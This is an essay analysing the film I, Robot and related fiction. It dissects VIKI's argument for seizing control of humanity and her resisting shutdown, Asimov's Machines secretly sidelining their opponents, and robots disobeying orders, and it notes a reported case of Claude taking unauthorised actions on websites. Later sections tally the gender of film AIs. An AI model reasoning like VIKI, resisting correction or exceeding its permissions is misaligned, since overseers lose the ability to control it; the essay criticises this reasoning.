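The second premise is a forecast that nobody in the film tests. The philosopher Christopher Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, points out that viewers have no reason to think VIKI has miscalculated, but they also have little reason to think she is right. Her best evidence is Lake Michigan, which has dried up and become a dump for old robots. Yet the rest of Chicago is so clean and orderly that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I, Robot* entry describes it as closer to a utopia than a dystopia. The premise sounds more plausible than it is because it combines two claims. Almost everyone agrees with the first, that people harm themselves. Will Smith, who plays Spooner, says in the studio's press kit that "we are our own worst enemy", and the computer Colossus believes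 the same. VIKI needs the much stronger claim that people will destroy themselves, since ordinary wars and pollution would hardly justify putting the whole population under guard.

VIKI's third premise requires her to compare the deaths she causes with the deaths she prevents. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and a takeover would kill a million of them. If only the number of deaths matters, the takeover is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. That threshold is very low, and it is even lower if future generations count. But if the takeover also had a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing extinction, perhaps because people fought back with nuclear weapons or because she made an error nobody could correct, that risk would cancel out a benefit of the same size. Nobody can forecast the fate of a species to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so her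 calculation doesn't justify as much confidence as she has.

VIKI also considers only two options, full control and none. She already ran a city's safety systems, so she could have published her forecast, refused to help with wars, or tried to persuade people. Any of these would have caused less harm than a curfew enforced by robots. If one of them had a fair chance of working, her own rule would have required her to try it before using force.

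VIKI's argument also depends heavily on what she counts as harm. She seems to include death and physical injury but not the loss of freedom, although she admits that "some freedoms must be surrendered". If being locked indoors is a harm, she has to weigh that harm to the whole population against the deaths and injuries she would prevent. Asimov often used the word more broadly than she does. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear.

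But a broader definition of harm could make matters worse. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to guard people from harm protect them from stress, unhealthy habits and every risky activity, until people have nothing left to do. The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* asks whether a robot built above all to prevent harm should stop people from smoking. It also links VIKI's plot to the Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Counting more things as harm gives a robot more reasons to respect people's freedom but also more reasons to interfere, and the First Law gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

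### From "a human being" to humanity

The First Law protects "a human being", but in her second speech VIKI tells Calvin, "To protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed." The First Law as written forbids this, because each person sacrificed is a human being injured by a robot. The philosopher Nikil Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, therefore thinks Calvin is right to accuse her of breaking the Laws. In his view, VIKI acts as if she had a further law, ranking above the other three, that protects humanity as a whole. Asimov eventually wrote such a law, but nobody mentions it in the film.

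Some evidence in the film supports Mukerji's reading. When NS-5s attack Spooner at the dump, the older robots stored there try to defend him. They have the same Three Laws as VIKI but conclude that they should protect the person in front of them. Lanning was therefore wrong to say that the Laws can lead only to revolution, unless he meant that any machine with enough intelligence and power would eventually interpret them as VIKI does.

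VIKI could have made a better argument without mentioning humanity as a whole. Wars kill individual human beings, and the First Law's inaction clause already requires her to protect every one of them. If she can do that only by injuring a few people, the law forbids her both to act and not to act, and it includes no rule for choosing between the two. Some of Asimov's robots suffer a mental collapse in this position, while his more sophisticated ones choose the lesser harm. VIKI could say that she is only doing the same on a very large scale. This argument doesn't require rewriting the law, but it relies on an assumption many people reject, that injuring one person to save others is no worse than failing to save them.

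Grau recognises VIKI's reasoning as utilitarian. Utilitarians judge an act by whether it produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone it affects. A standard objection is that a doctor could then be right to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, which most people think would be wrong even if it did produce the most happiness. Grau suggests that viewers side with Spooner for the same reason. He also notes that viewers may resent being governed for their own good, but thinks such treatment is offensive largely because the people in charge so often misjudge what is good for others. That part of the complaint doesn't apply if VIKI is right about the danger, though people can still object to being confined even if it makes them safer.

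Grau nevertheless thinks it is too early to rule out utilitarian robots. Utilitarianism can require people to set aside the attachments and projects that make their lives meaningful, but designers could build a robot that had none to give up. This would answer the objection that the theory demands too much of whoever follows it, but not the objection about the patient on the operating table.

Grau also describes VIKI's conduct too favourably. He observes that the audience doesn't see her or her robots kill anyone while they take control, and that one robot claims to be trying to avoid human losses. But someone strangled Robertson, presumably on her orders. Her robots also try several times to kill Spooner, and one says it is authorised to terminate him. These attacks are consistent with her reasoning, because Spooner threatens her plan, and they show that she is willing to sacrifice anyone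 who tries to stop her.

Calvin's objections have no effect on VIKI because the First Law outranks the duty to obey. Once VIKI believes that people will come to harm without her, she has to refuse any order to stop, because obeying would allow that harm. The Third Law ranks a robot's survival last, but because VIKI believes that humanity depends on her, the First Law itself requires her to defend herself. Rules meant to keep her obedient thus give her two common instrumental goals, staying switched on and gaining power. This is the worst fault in the Laws, because a robot can exploit it without reasoning about humanity as a whole. A household robot that expected its owner to drive dangerously could, by the same reasoning, ignore an order to hand over the car keys.

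### The girl in the river

Spooner hates robots because of an accident some years before the story begins. A lorry hit two cars and pushed them into a river, trapping Spooner in one and a 12-year-old girl named Sarah in the other. A passing NS-4, the model before the NS-5, dived in. Spooner shouted at it to save the girl, but it saved him and she drowned. He tells Calvin that the robot put his chance of survival at 45% and Sarah's at 11%, and Grau gives the same figures.

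If the robot could rescue only one of them and every life counted equally, Spooner was the clear choice, because a rescue attempt had a 45% chance of saving him and an 11% chance of saving Sarah. The robot would have gone to Sarah only if her life counted for more than about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45 ÷ 0.11).

Spooner complains that 11% was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. Grau thinks that Spooner objects to the robot for calculating at all, but he also considers whether Spooner might mean that it miscalculated, since a child has more of her life ahead of her. Sarah's age alone would not have changed the result. If Spooner could expect another 45 years and Sarah another 70, the robot would save about 20 years of life on average by going to him (0.45 × 45) and about 8 by going to her (0.11 × 70). She would have needed more than 180 years ahead of her to make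 up the difference. Grau adds that she may have had more capacity for joy than the grumpy Spooner, and more people who would miss her, but he admits that this is a stretch.

That explanation is plausible, though Spooner himself cites a number. He may believe that a rescuer should try to save a child first whenever there is a reasonable chance. Many people would agree, and a robot could follow that rule as easily as any other. If so, the robot's mistake was treating the two lives as equal, rather than relying on arithmetic.

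The robot also ignored Spooner's order to make a different choice, even though he was the one who stood to lose by it. A human rescuer might have given his wishes some weight. Under the Laws, his order did not count because obeying it would have lowered the expected number of survivors. VIKI does the same to everyone in the city when she protects them against their will.

In other respects the two cases are very different. The NS-4 could not save both people, and it didn't put either of them in danger. VIKI attacks people who would otherwise have been safe that night, to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Someone could therefore approve of the robot's choice at the river and still condemn VIKI. The film encourages viewers to reject both as the same kind of cold logic, which makes VIKI's argument look easier to dismiss than it is.

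### Sonny's objection

VIKI asks Sonny whether he sees the logic of her plan. He says he does, but that it seems too heartless, and he continues helping Spooner destroy her.

Sonny's objection that VIKI's plan seems heartless is an incomplete reply to her argument. He doesn't say that her forecast is wrong or that she has misread the First Law, and she could answer that a surgeon's work would also look heartless to someone who did not understand it. But when a valid argument leads to a clearly unacceptable conclusion, that is a reason to think one of its premises is false, even before anyone has found out which one. Sonny's reaction is reasonable if he means that VIKI has left out something important, such as what it is like for people to live under guard. It would be more convincing if he said so, because people have also called vaccination and the abolition of old customs heartless.

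Spooner soon puts Sonny to a similar test. Sonny is carrying the nanites that can destroy VIKI when Calvin is about to fall to her death, and Spooner orders him to save her. By VIKI's reasoning, and probably by the NS-4's, one woman should not come before everybody else. Grau connects the scene with the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that a man who stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife has had "one thought too many". Sonny throws the nanites to Spooner and saves Calvin, and Spooner uses them to destroy VIKI. Because both rescues succeed, the film doesn't show what harm saving Calvin might have done.

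Sonny can refuse VIKI only because Lanning gave him the power to disobey the Laws, which also allowed him to kill Lanning. Sonny's ability to set rules aside is thus the film's answer to a machine that follows them too far, and the audience trusts him because he is kind and funny. Mukerji warns that viewers may prefer robots like Sonny because they like him, not because they have thought the matter through. A manufacturer that sold millions of robots with Sonny's freedom would have to be sure they all had his character.

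### Asimov's own ruling machines

VIKI's plan comes from Asimov, although the film's plot does not. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*, four computers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices that they have begun to make small errors. Members of an anti-Machine movement keep losing money or influence as a result. Calvin, an old woman in this story, works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole, and concluded that humanity needs them. So they push opponents who could do damage out of their positions, and keep this secret because people would be upset to learn that they were no longer in charge.

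The Machines and VIKI share a premise, but the Machines cause a few people to lose their jobs, whereas VIKI imposes a curfew on whole cities. This counts against VIKI on her own terms, since it suggests that a machine in her position could rule with far less violence. But the Machines' rule is harder to resist. Spooner can fight VIKI because she has revealed herself, while Byerley learns of the Machines' control only after they have it, and nobody could take it back without wrecking the economy. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin is pleased because she thinks that humanity was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand, and that the Machines at least mean well.

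Critics disagree about whether the film improved on this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction complains that the film replaces Asimov's pacifism and optimism with violence and cynicism, and shows little understanding of his answers. Christianity Today's reviewer agrees that the film reverses Asimov's vision, but thinks it is right to do so because human safety may not be the highest good. Both descriptions fit. Asimov said he began writing robot stories partly because he was tired of robots that turned on their makers, and the film named after his book is about such robots. But the film also lets people reject an arrangement that his characters can only accept.

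Asimov turned the Machines' reasoning into an explicit rule in *Robots and Empire* (1985). The robot Daneel calls it the Zeroth Law because it comes before the First. Under this law, a robot must not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. The other laws apply only where they do not conflict with it. A robot named Giskard is the first to act on it, and the effort destroys his brain because he cannot be certain that his action will benefit humanity. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the law has never worked well in practice. He explains that a robot can estimate an injury to a person, but that humanity is an abstraction.

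VIKI and Giskard both accept harm to some people for the sake of humanity, but Giskard cannot bear being unsure about it, whereas VIKI calls her logic undeniable. Asimov thus gave his Zeroth Law a partial safeguard, since a robot that is unsure what is good for humanity suffers badly if it acts on a guess. The safeguard is not very reliable, because a robot that was wrongly certain would not suffer.

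### "3 Laws Unsafe" and the written principles of 2026

On July 15, 2004, the day before the film opened in American cinemas, a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence launched a website named "3 Laws Unsafe". The Institute wanted to make sure that future AI would be humane. Its executive director, Tyler Emerson, observed in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004) that many people took the Three Laws seriously as a way to guide real AI. He called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking as an approach to moral AI". The site was to have articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list.

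The worry that people took the Laws seriously was plausible. The studio's press kit claims that Asimov's ideas "even govern the way real roboticists and researchers tackle artificial intelligence", which was an exaggeration in 2004. Still, Emerson's announcement rejects the Laws without much argument. It is clearer about the alternative, which was to create a mind that was "humane in nature" instead of taking any mind and adding constraints to it. VIKI illustrates why the Institute wanted this. She has no concern for people beyond what the Laws demand, so when she finds a reading that permits her to imprison them, she has no other reason not to. Sonny is closer to what the Institute had in mind. But "humane in nature" only describes the goal, and the announcement mentions only "advanced technical research" as the means of reaching it.

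AI companies now write long documents about how their models should behave, and in one respect they have come to agree with the Institute. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, around five values because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions and OpenAI sets firm boundaries, whereas the Institute seemed to hope to rely on values alone.

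The companies depart most from Asimov in how they rank priorities. His First Law puts preventing harm above obeying people, and VIKI uses it to justify disobeying them. Under Anthropic's constitution, not undermining appropriate human oversight should generally come before Claude's other ethical aims during the present stage of AI development. Anthropic gives this priority because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or bad values that nobody, including the model, has noticed. If Claude came to believe VIKI's argument, it would therefore be expected to say so and leave the decision to people. The constitution's absolute prohibitions also have no inaction clause. They forbid Claude to help make biological weapons, for example, but do not require it to do whatever it takes to stop others from making them.

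This order has a drawback that Asimov's does not. A robot that put human control first might stand by while the people in control did something terrible, which is why the constitution refers to appropriate oversight rather than simple obedience. A more basic difference is that Asimov's robots cannot knowingly break the Laws, which are part of how their brains work, while a company can only train a model towards its written principles and then test how well the training worked. Claude took unauthorised actions on live websites in 2026, when its constitution was already in force.

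## How often film machines are made male or female, good or bad

A machine has no sex unless somebody gives it one. The central computer in the original script of *I, Robot* was called Hector, and it became VIKI through a new name, a woman's face and voice, and the pronoun "she". These cues are part of a character's gender presentation, which is anything in its body, face, voice, name or pronouns that makes it seem male, female or neither. A single character can't show whether film machines are usually male, or whether the female ones are more often villains, so answering those questions requires counting many characters.

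### Body, voice and pronoun

Chris Noessel's *Gendered AI* (2019), a series of posts on his blog Sci-fi interfaces, uses a detailed count of characters to examine how films and television treat AIs of different gender presentation. He began it after a Twitter discussion in which people remarked that most fictional AI is male and that female AI is often subservient or sexualised. His list has 327 characters, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Upgrade* (2018). It includes replicants, because people manufacture them, but leaves out cyborgs with human brains.

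Noessel recorded four cues for each character: sex organs, which films usually imply rather than show; other physical features, such as facial hair or the proportions of shoulders and hips; voice; and the pronouns other characters use. He merged voice and pronouns into one "social" cue. Gigolo Joe, the robot prostitute in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, is biologically male because his job requires it. R2-D2 in *Star Wars* has no human voice and no male physical features, but everyone calls him "he". WALL-E's only male cue is his voice.

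Sci-fi interfaces reports that these cues overwhelmingly agree, although a film could mix them, for example by putting a male voice in a female body. Machines with female sex organs also have female bodies and voices, and machines with female bodies have female voices or pronouns. Noessel could therefore sort most gendered machines by their most physical cue, as biologically, bodily or socially male or female.

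Sometimes a character chooses the machine's gender. Jones (2025) notes in *Female Robots and AI in Science Fiction Cinema* that Nathan deliberately makes Ava female through her form, face, voice and behaviour. Rotwang makes his robot female to deceive the workers. According to Sci-fi interfaces, Skynet has no gender until *Terminator Salvation* (2009), where it appears to a character named Marcus as a woman he has met. It has calculated that her face is the easiest for him to process, and it offers to imitate someone else if he prefers. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015) it takes over a man's body. Noessel treats Skynet as genderfluid, so he does not count the most famous evil machine on his list as male.

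People will assign a gender to a machine on the basis of small cues, such as the pitch of its voice or the length of its hair. *How Can I Help You?*, a paper on which gender people think suits a conversational agent, describes an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people associated a high-pitched synthetic voice with a female computer and a low-pitched one with a male computer. In another experiment, by Eyssel and Hegel, people thought a short-haired robot more assertive and a long-haired one warmer, and they thought repair work suited the "male" robot better. But gender cues don't always change how people judge a machine. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of experiments with humanoid robots, includes one in which a female robot attracted more donations than a male one, and another, by Nomura and Takagi, in which the robot's gender made no significant difference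 to how polite or assertive people thought it was. A director who gives a computer a woman's voice can therefore be fairly sure that audiences will think of it as female, but can't be sure how they will judge it.

### Two male machines to one female

For every female character, Noessel found about two male characters and 0.75 that were neither or had more than one gender. In a list of 327 characters, that is roughly 174 male, 87 female and 65 others.

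This imbalance is fairly ordinary for the film industry. Female characters had 38% of the speaking roles in the top-grossing American films of 2025, according to San Diego State University's *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*. About a third of Noessel's gendered machines are female, and many of the machines he counted come from much older films. Women have an even smaller share of the leading roles in science fiction. Of 211 major science fiction films from 2009 to 2018, only 29 had a woman as the sole lead and another 66 had a female co-lead, according to a count cited in *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026).

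Male machines outnumber female ones by two to one on average, but the imbalance is much larger among the least human machines. Biologically male and female characters are about equally common. Males outnumber females by two to one among machines that have a gendered body but no sexual function, and by five to one among those with only a voice or a pronoun to indicate gender. The gender of this last group would be easiest to change, since that would take only a different actor or a few altered words in the script.

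Noessel checked whether a shortage of female voice actors might explain this. On a large job site for voice actors, he found 42,786 non-union men and 24,347 non-union women, a ratio of less than two to one, and the numbers of union men and women were closer to equal. He thinks writers make a machine male unless they have a reason not to. To test this, he judged whether each character's gender mattered to the plot. It matters somewhat in *Her* (2013), where a man falls in love with his operating system, Samantha, but the robot BB-8 in *Star Wars* could be female without changing the plot. Sci-fi interfaces reports that machines are female more often than chance would predict when their gender matters to the plot, and male or genderless more often when it doesn't. In a guest post there, the voice interface designer Cathy Pearl suspects that the builders would have added a pink bow if George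 Lucas had asked for a female R2-D2, although they would only have needed to change the pronoun.

Animated films offer some independent support for the pattern that the further a character is from human, the more likely it is to be male. In *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise characters in 224 popular films and measured how long each was on screen. Women and girls get more screen time in animation than in live action, but only as human characters. Men voice non-human characters at roughly four times the rate women do. Most of these non-human characters are animals, so the finding isn't directly about AI, and screen time is a different measure from a count of characters.

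Noessel also found that machines that could pass for human are female significantly more often than male, while humanlike robots that are recognisably robots, such as the Iron Giant, are more often male. Machines that look mechanical tend to have no gender. Noessel connects this to the old habit of pairing a beautiful woman with an unattractive man. Another, simpler reason may be that writers mainly make a machine female when the plot includes romance or sex, and then usually want her to look human as well.

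Film AIs are more often male than female, but the reverse is true of voices without bodies. Sci-fi interfaces counts eight female voices among disembodied AIs and only one male, JARVIS, Tony Stark's assistant in the Marvel films. This result depends heavily on how Noessel defines disembodied. He puts HAL in a separate "architectural" group, for machines built into the walls around people, although most viewers would probably call HAL a voice without a body. Counting HAL as disembodied would cut the ratio to four to one.

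### Makers and masters

The characters who make film machines are nearly all male. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues started with 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films released between 1920 and 2020 and identified 142 that featured AI. Of these, 86 showed or mentioned somebody who made it. Of the 116 makers, 107 are male and 9 (8%) are female. The nine include Susan Calvin in *I, Robot*, and the earliest is Frau Farbissina in the first *Austin Powers* film (1997). Of the 38 makers the films present as geniuses, 37 are male.

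The real AI workforce is also mostly male, but less so, at 78%. The category of makers is rather broad. The 116 makers include nine companies led by men, as well as some robots and aliens. One of the nine female makers is a cartoon emoji who runs a company. Without the companies and non-humans, 88 men and 7 women remain, so the group is still 93% male.

These figures describe the people who build machines and don't show whether the machines are good or bad. They help explain why so many films about female machines are also about the men who made them. In 19 of the 86 films, a male maker creates a humanlike AI to satisfy a desire of his own, most often to replace someone he has lost. Cave and colleagues did not report how many of those AIs were female.

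Noessel found a similar pattern among masters, meaning whoever a machine has to obey. Male masters outnumber female ones by about twelve to one, and female machines with a master are more likely than chance would predict to serve a man. He found only five cases of a female master. One is VIKI, master of the NS-5 robots, and two others are Skynet using a woman's face.

Female machines are not more subservient overall, which surprised Noessel. Compared with what chance would predict, the sample of 327 characters has two more female machines with free will (0.61% of the sample) and four fewer that slavishly follow orders (1.15%). He suggests that people remember subservient female machines because such characters reflect how real women have been treated.

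### Good and evil

Noessel rated each character on a five-step scale from very good to very evil. WALL-E is very good, JARVIS is somewhat good, and Marvin, the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, is neutral. David, the android in *Prometheus*, is somewhat evil, and Skynet is very evil. Roughly equal numbers of characters are good, neutral and evil, with slightly more evil than good.

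Female machines cluster nearer the neutral middle of the scale, and male ones appear more often at both extremes. Female machines with bodies lean towards somewhat evil, while those that are female only by voice or pronoun are mostly neutral. VIKI probably belongs in the group with bodies, because Noessel found no masters that were female only by voice or pronoun, and so must have counted her face as a bodily cue.

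He found these patterns by comparing the number of characters in each combination with the number expected by chance. About 7% of his characters are very good and about 10% are biologically female. If goodness and gender were unrelated, 0.7% of all characters (0.07 × 0.10) would be both, or 2.289 out of 327. He counted 2, a difference of less than 0.1% of the sample, so biologically female machines are very good about as often as expected by chance.

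This comparison corrects for there being twice as many male machines as female ones, which could otherwise put male machines ahead in every category from very good to very evil. It doesn't explain why a pattern exists, and where the numbers are small, reclassifying one character can change the result. If Noessel moved one biologically female character up to very good, the number of such characters in that category would be 3, about 31% more than chance predicts.

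He also ran chi-square tests, which add up the differences between actual and expected counts across a whole table and estimate how often luck alone would produce a total that large. He concluded that the patterns could not be wholly dismissed as noise. But a test of the whole table doesn't show which combination is responsible, and it is unreliable when many expected counts are below about five. Noessel's detailed tables have 11 gender categories and five steps of goodness, so the average cell holds only six characters, and the expected count for the cell in his example is 2.289. The test also requires the characters to be independent of each other, but many come from the same series. For example, most of the machines that obey reluctantly are the crew from a single episode of *Black Mirror*.

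The coding is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Noessel calls his goodness scale "wholly subjective", and he scored the characters himself, knowing their gender. He describes himself as a feminist and warns that his views may have affected the coding. Viewers who see Ava as an escaped prisoner would score her very differently from those who see her as a villain, and a tendency towards "somewhat evil" among embodied female machines depends on many such judgments. Having two people code every character independently would at least show how often they disagree. Bamman and colleagues did this for a sample of 224 animated characters and got 94% agreement, though their coders only had to decide whether a character was human, animal or something else.

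One of Noessel's rules may also exaggerate the male lead among the worst villains. Sci-fi interfaces explains that a character who must obey someone else can be rated somewhat evil at most, since the evil may be the master's. Only machines with free will can therefore be rated very evil, and male machines have free will more often than chance predicts, by 3.5% of the sample, or about 11 characters.

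### Are female AIs villains more often?

For *Artificial women in science fiction film*, Molina García, Franco and Tajahuerce Ángel (2024) used an IMDb keyword search to find 83 characters in 62 films, including VIKI, Samantha and a number of cyborgs and clones. They watched the films and filled in a form on each character's looks, personality, work and role in the story. The most common stereotype was "object of desire", at 30%, followed by "villain", at 19%, or about 16 characters. They judged 70% of the characters to be hypersexualised, and 71% suffer physical violence.

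All 83 characters are female, so these figures can't show that female machines are worse than male ones, or that films treat them worse. Many male film robots also come to a violent end. The search was for machines that look female, which favours those with bodies and probably raises the share that seem sexualised. The 19% may also undercount villains, because the form had separate labels for "bad girl", "femme fatale" and "black widow", any of which could describe a woman who kills people. The figure is therefore not comparable with Noessel's, although both counts include many female machines that are dangerous without being the main villain.

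Neither count supports the idea that female AIs are villains more often than male ones. If only very evil machines count as villains, male machines appear to be villains more often in Noessel's data, though his rule about obedience may explain some of the difference. If somewhat evil machines count too, the gap narrows and might reverse, but his sample is too small and his coding too subjective to tell. Male villains are very probably more common in absolute numbers, because there are two male machines for every female one, and female machines would have to be villains at twice the male rate to equal their number. Noessel's list ends in 2018, so it misses the killer doll in *M3GAN* (2022), and the counts from 2025 and 2026 cover film characters in general rather than machines.

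Bamman and colleagues looked at the screen time of heroes and villains and found that, in live-action films of this century, women have been antagonists far less often than men. In animated films they found no meaningful difference between the sexes. If female machines are villains about as often as male ones, they resemble animated characters more than they resemble the women in live-action films, who are usually on the hero's side. Critics may therefore be right to find the number of dangerous artificial women striking, even though artificial men are dangerous at least as often.

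## Female machines in command and how critics read them

Counting heroes and villains doesn't show how a machine gets people to do what it wants. Ava and VIKI are both dangerous, but Ava has to charm a man into reprogramming the locks that hold her, while VIKI can order robots to keep a city indoors. VIKI is a forceful female AI, meaning a female-presenting machine that holds authority over people and uses it openly. Such a machine's authority may come from the law or from control of something people depend on, such as weapons, robots or a building. It uses that authority openly if people know who is giving the orders.

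### Seducers, servants, companions and rulers

The robot double in *Metropolis* gets her power from attraction. *From Maria to Siri* (Duyar, 2025) contrasts the real Maria, who teaches and comforts, with the copy, who entrances rich men by dancing in a nightclub. The copy also stirs up the workers, which looks more like leadership, but they follow her because they think she is Maria. She would lose that authority if she admitted she was a robot. Ava in *Ex Machina* is also a seducer, since her only hold over Caleb is his desire and pity for her.

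In *The Stepford Wives* (1975), the men of a Connecticut suburb murder their wives and replace them with identical robots that are content to clean, cook and please. In *Gender Imaginaries in sci-fi and real-life AI*, Moratti, Hellstrand and colleagues (2026) see the converted wives of the 2004 remake instead as secretly scheming to take over the suburb and eventually the world. They think this portrays women as dangerous unless men keep them in check. But the character with the grand plan is Claire, a human scientist who hides her control of the town behind a robot husband.

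Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, is a companion to her user, Theodore, and never rules anybody. She influences him through intimacy and sends his letters to a publisher without asking him. She and all the other operating systems eventually leave their users, which puts her outside human control.

VIKI seems to be an obedient building manager until the night of the curfew, and only then fits the forceful type. PAL, the phone assistant in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), changes from servant to ruler even faster. Her inventor announces on stage that a new line of robots will replace her, so she takes control of the robots and has them round up humanity to launch it into space. PAL shows that a forceful female AI needn't be motherly, because she doesn't claim to be protecting anyone and is angry that people threw her away.

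M3GAN is harder to classify as a machine in command. Gemma, a toy designer, builds her to look after Gemma's orphaned niece, Cady, which gives M3GAN some authority over a child. But M3GAN commits her early killings in secret. She tells Gemma only near the end that she now answers to herself and means to raise Cady alone. By then she is a forceful AI, though only within one household.

In the sequel, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), she returns as an ally against AMELIA, a military android whom Dame Magazine's *Even AI Robots Don't Want to Submit to the Patriarchy* (2025) calls more evil and more powerful. AMELIA is violent, but she commands no people, so she is not a ruler. Judge Maddox, the AI judge played by Rebecca Ferguson in *Mercy* (2026), is closer to one. She gives a detective 90 minutes to show that he did not murder his wife, or he will be executed. Everyone knows that she is in charge and that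 the law put her there. She starts out doing exactly the job people gave her, so a woman's face on a powerful machine doesn't by itself make a rogue AI story.

Critics sometimes treat seduction as the female machine's only weapon. Sung (2023), in *Becoming Woman Before Becoming Human*, argues that machine villains have shifted from stoic males such as HAL to alluring females such as Ava and Samantha. She examined the 100 highest-grossing films with an important robot, cyborg or AI character. None of those characters was female between 1950 and 1990, but 47% were in the 2000s and 57% in the 2010s. These figures cover all important characters, not just villains, and Sung found that the female ones mostly had service roles. Her claim about villains rests on a few examples, and Samantha is barely a villain. VIKI and PAL don't fit the pattern, because neither tries to attract anyone.

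### The monstrous-feminine and the test of a mind

The film scholar Barbara Creed coined the term "monstrous-feminine" for female monsters in horror films who frighten audiences specifically as women, for example as mothers or as threats to male power. *Deconstructing Ex Machina (2014)* (2024) applies the idea to AI. It divides "built women" into the compliant, who satisfy a male fantasy, and the monstrous, who embody a male fear. It draws on Freud's theory of castration anxiety, in which a boy's fear that his father will castrate him shapes how he later sees women. On this account, a man who builds an ideal woman is trying to master that fear, and the fear returns when she disobeys.

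The article follows this through who looks at whom, as two women built by men to be looked at begin to watch and plan. Nathan watches everyone in his house on camera, and Caleb watches Ava from his bedroom. Ava then causes power cuts that shut off Nathan's cameras, chooses clothes that will appeal to Caleb, and looks straight back at him through the screen. Before the killing, she whispers to Kyoko, the robot Nathan uses as a servant and for sex, and neither Nathan nor the audience can hear what she says.

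This is a good account of *Ex Machina* because it explains details that a plain escape story would not need, such as Ava's choice of dress and the scene in which Kyoko peels off her skin in front of Caleb. It is weaker as a general theory of female machines, because obedient machines fit the fantasy and disobedient ones fit the fear, which makes it hard to think of a film that would count against it. Ava may also be frightening simply because she stabs one man and leaves another locked in. The article leaves open whether the film is feminist or a kind of "technological misogyny", since Ava wins her freedom by using the body that men designed for her.

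It also fits VIKI poorly. The article describes male AI killers as active attackers and female ones as less aggressive, but VIKI attacks a city. She is monstrous, but nobody built her to be desirable, and her plan doesn't depend on men wanting her.

Jones compares Ava with the hero of *Chappie* (2015), a police robot with a male voice. Both are conscious machines fighting to stay alive. Chappie shows that he has a mind by learning, reasoning and making moral choices, and the people around him regard him as a marvel and a threat. Ava has to show hers by appealing to Caleb sexually and then manipulating him. Chappie's creator supports his independence, whereas Nathan plans to replace Ava even if she passes his test. Jones later studied 80 British and American live-action films to find out whether femininity is usually the defining feature of female robots. She concludes that older films mostly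 show submissive machines that men control, while more recent ones increasingly show female machines that refuse to submit, survive their rebellions and keep the audience's sympathy.

The contrast is real, but two films from the same year are too few to establish a rule. Ava's test involves more than sex appeal, since she has to understand what Caleb believes, catch him lying and plan several steps ahead. Some male machines also prove themselves through feeling. The robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* does so by loving his adoptive mother, and Sonny does so partly through his dreams and his friendship with Spooner. One critic found female bodies in science fiction passive and self-sacrificing, but Jones herself replies that films often present Sonny and C-3PO the same way. VIKI, like Chappie, shows her mind by reasoning. She is arguably the most intellectual character in her film,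 and Sonny, who is male, answers her with an appeal to the heart.

### The mother who becomes a jailer

VIKI tells people that they are like children, so she is naturally seen as a mother whose protection has turned into imprisonment. *I Am Mother* (2019) is the clearest film of this kind. A robot called Mother, with a woman's voice, raises a girl in a sealed bunker after humanity has died out. The girl eventually learns that Mother caused the extinction. Mother valued human life, judged that people were destroying themselves, and decided to start again with children she would bring up better. Her premises are close to VIKI's, but she acts on them by raising children one at a time, and she is tender as well as frightening.

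M3GAN is a smaller-scale example of a female machine in command. In *Domestic AI Is the New Monstrous Feminine*, Schaefer describes her as a machine meant to act as a mother in the body of a girl. Like the voice assistant Alexa, she takes on work long expected of women, in her case comforting a child and teaching her manners. Schaefer argues that the film shows American society still finds it abnormal for a woman not to want to mother and for a girl to swear. Dame Magazine similarly sees M3GAN as a kind of wife for Gemma, the breadwinner, and as a symptom of Gemma's supposed failure as a mother. In both readings, the film's anxiety is at least as much about the woman who delegated the care as about the machine that provides it.

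That part of the reading doesn't fit *I, Robot*. Nobody left a child in VIKI's care, and company executives and city officials gave her power. She also shows none of the attachment that makes Mother and M3GAN disturbing. Rulers have long compared citizens to children, and governing people for their own good is usually called "paternalism", from the Latin for father. Viewers who see VIKI as a mother are probably responding to her voice and face more than to her argument.

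### Gyuris and the reversed panopticon

*Fordított panoptikon* ("Reversed Panopticon"), a Hungarian article by Gyuris (2023), gives the fullest gender reading of VIKI. The panopticon is a prison design by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, with cells in a ring around a central watchtower. Prisoners can never tell whether the guard is looking, so they behave as though he always is. The historian Michel Foucault made it a model of modern power, in which whoever sees without being seen is in control.

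As a detective, Spooner should be the guard in the tower, with the right to watch other people and find out their secrets. But when his investigation leads him to U.S. Robotics, he discovers that the company's machines have been watching him. Gyuris compares this to switching off the tower's blinding light, so that hundreds of eyes look back at the guard from the cells. Spooner was already uneasy about technology. He fills his flat with old-fashioned things and hates robots, although he has an artificial arm. Gyuris interprets his unease as a masculine fear of losing control and becoming an object for someone else to study.

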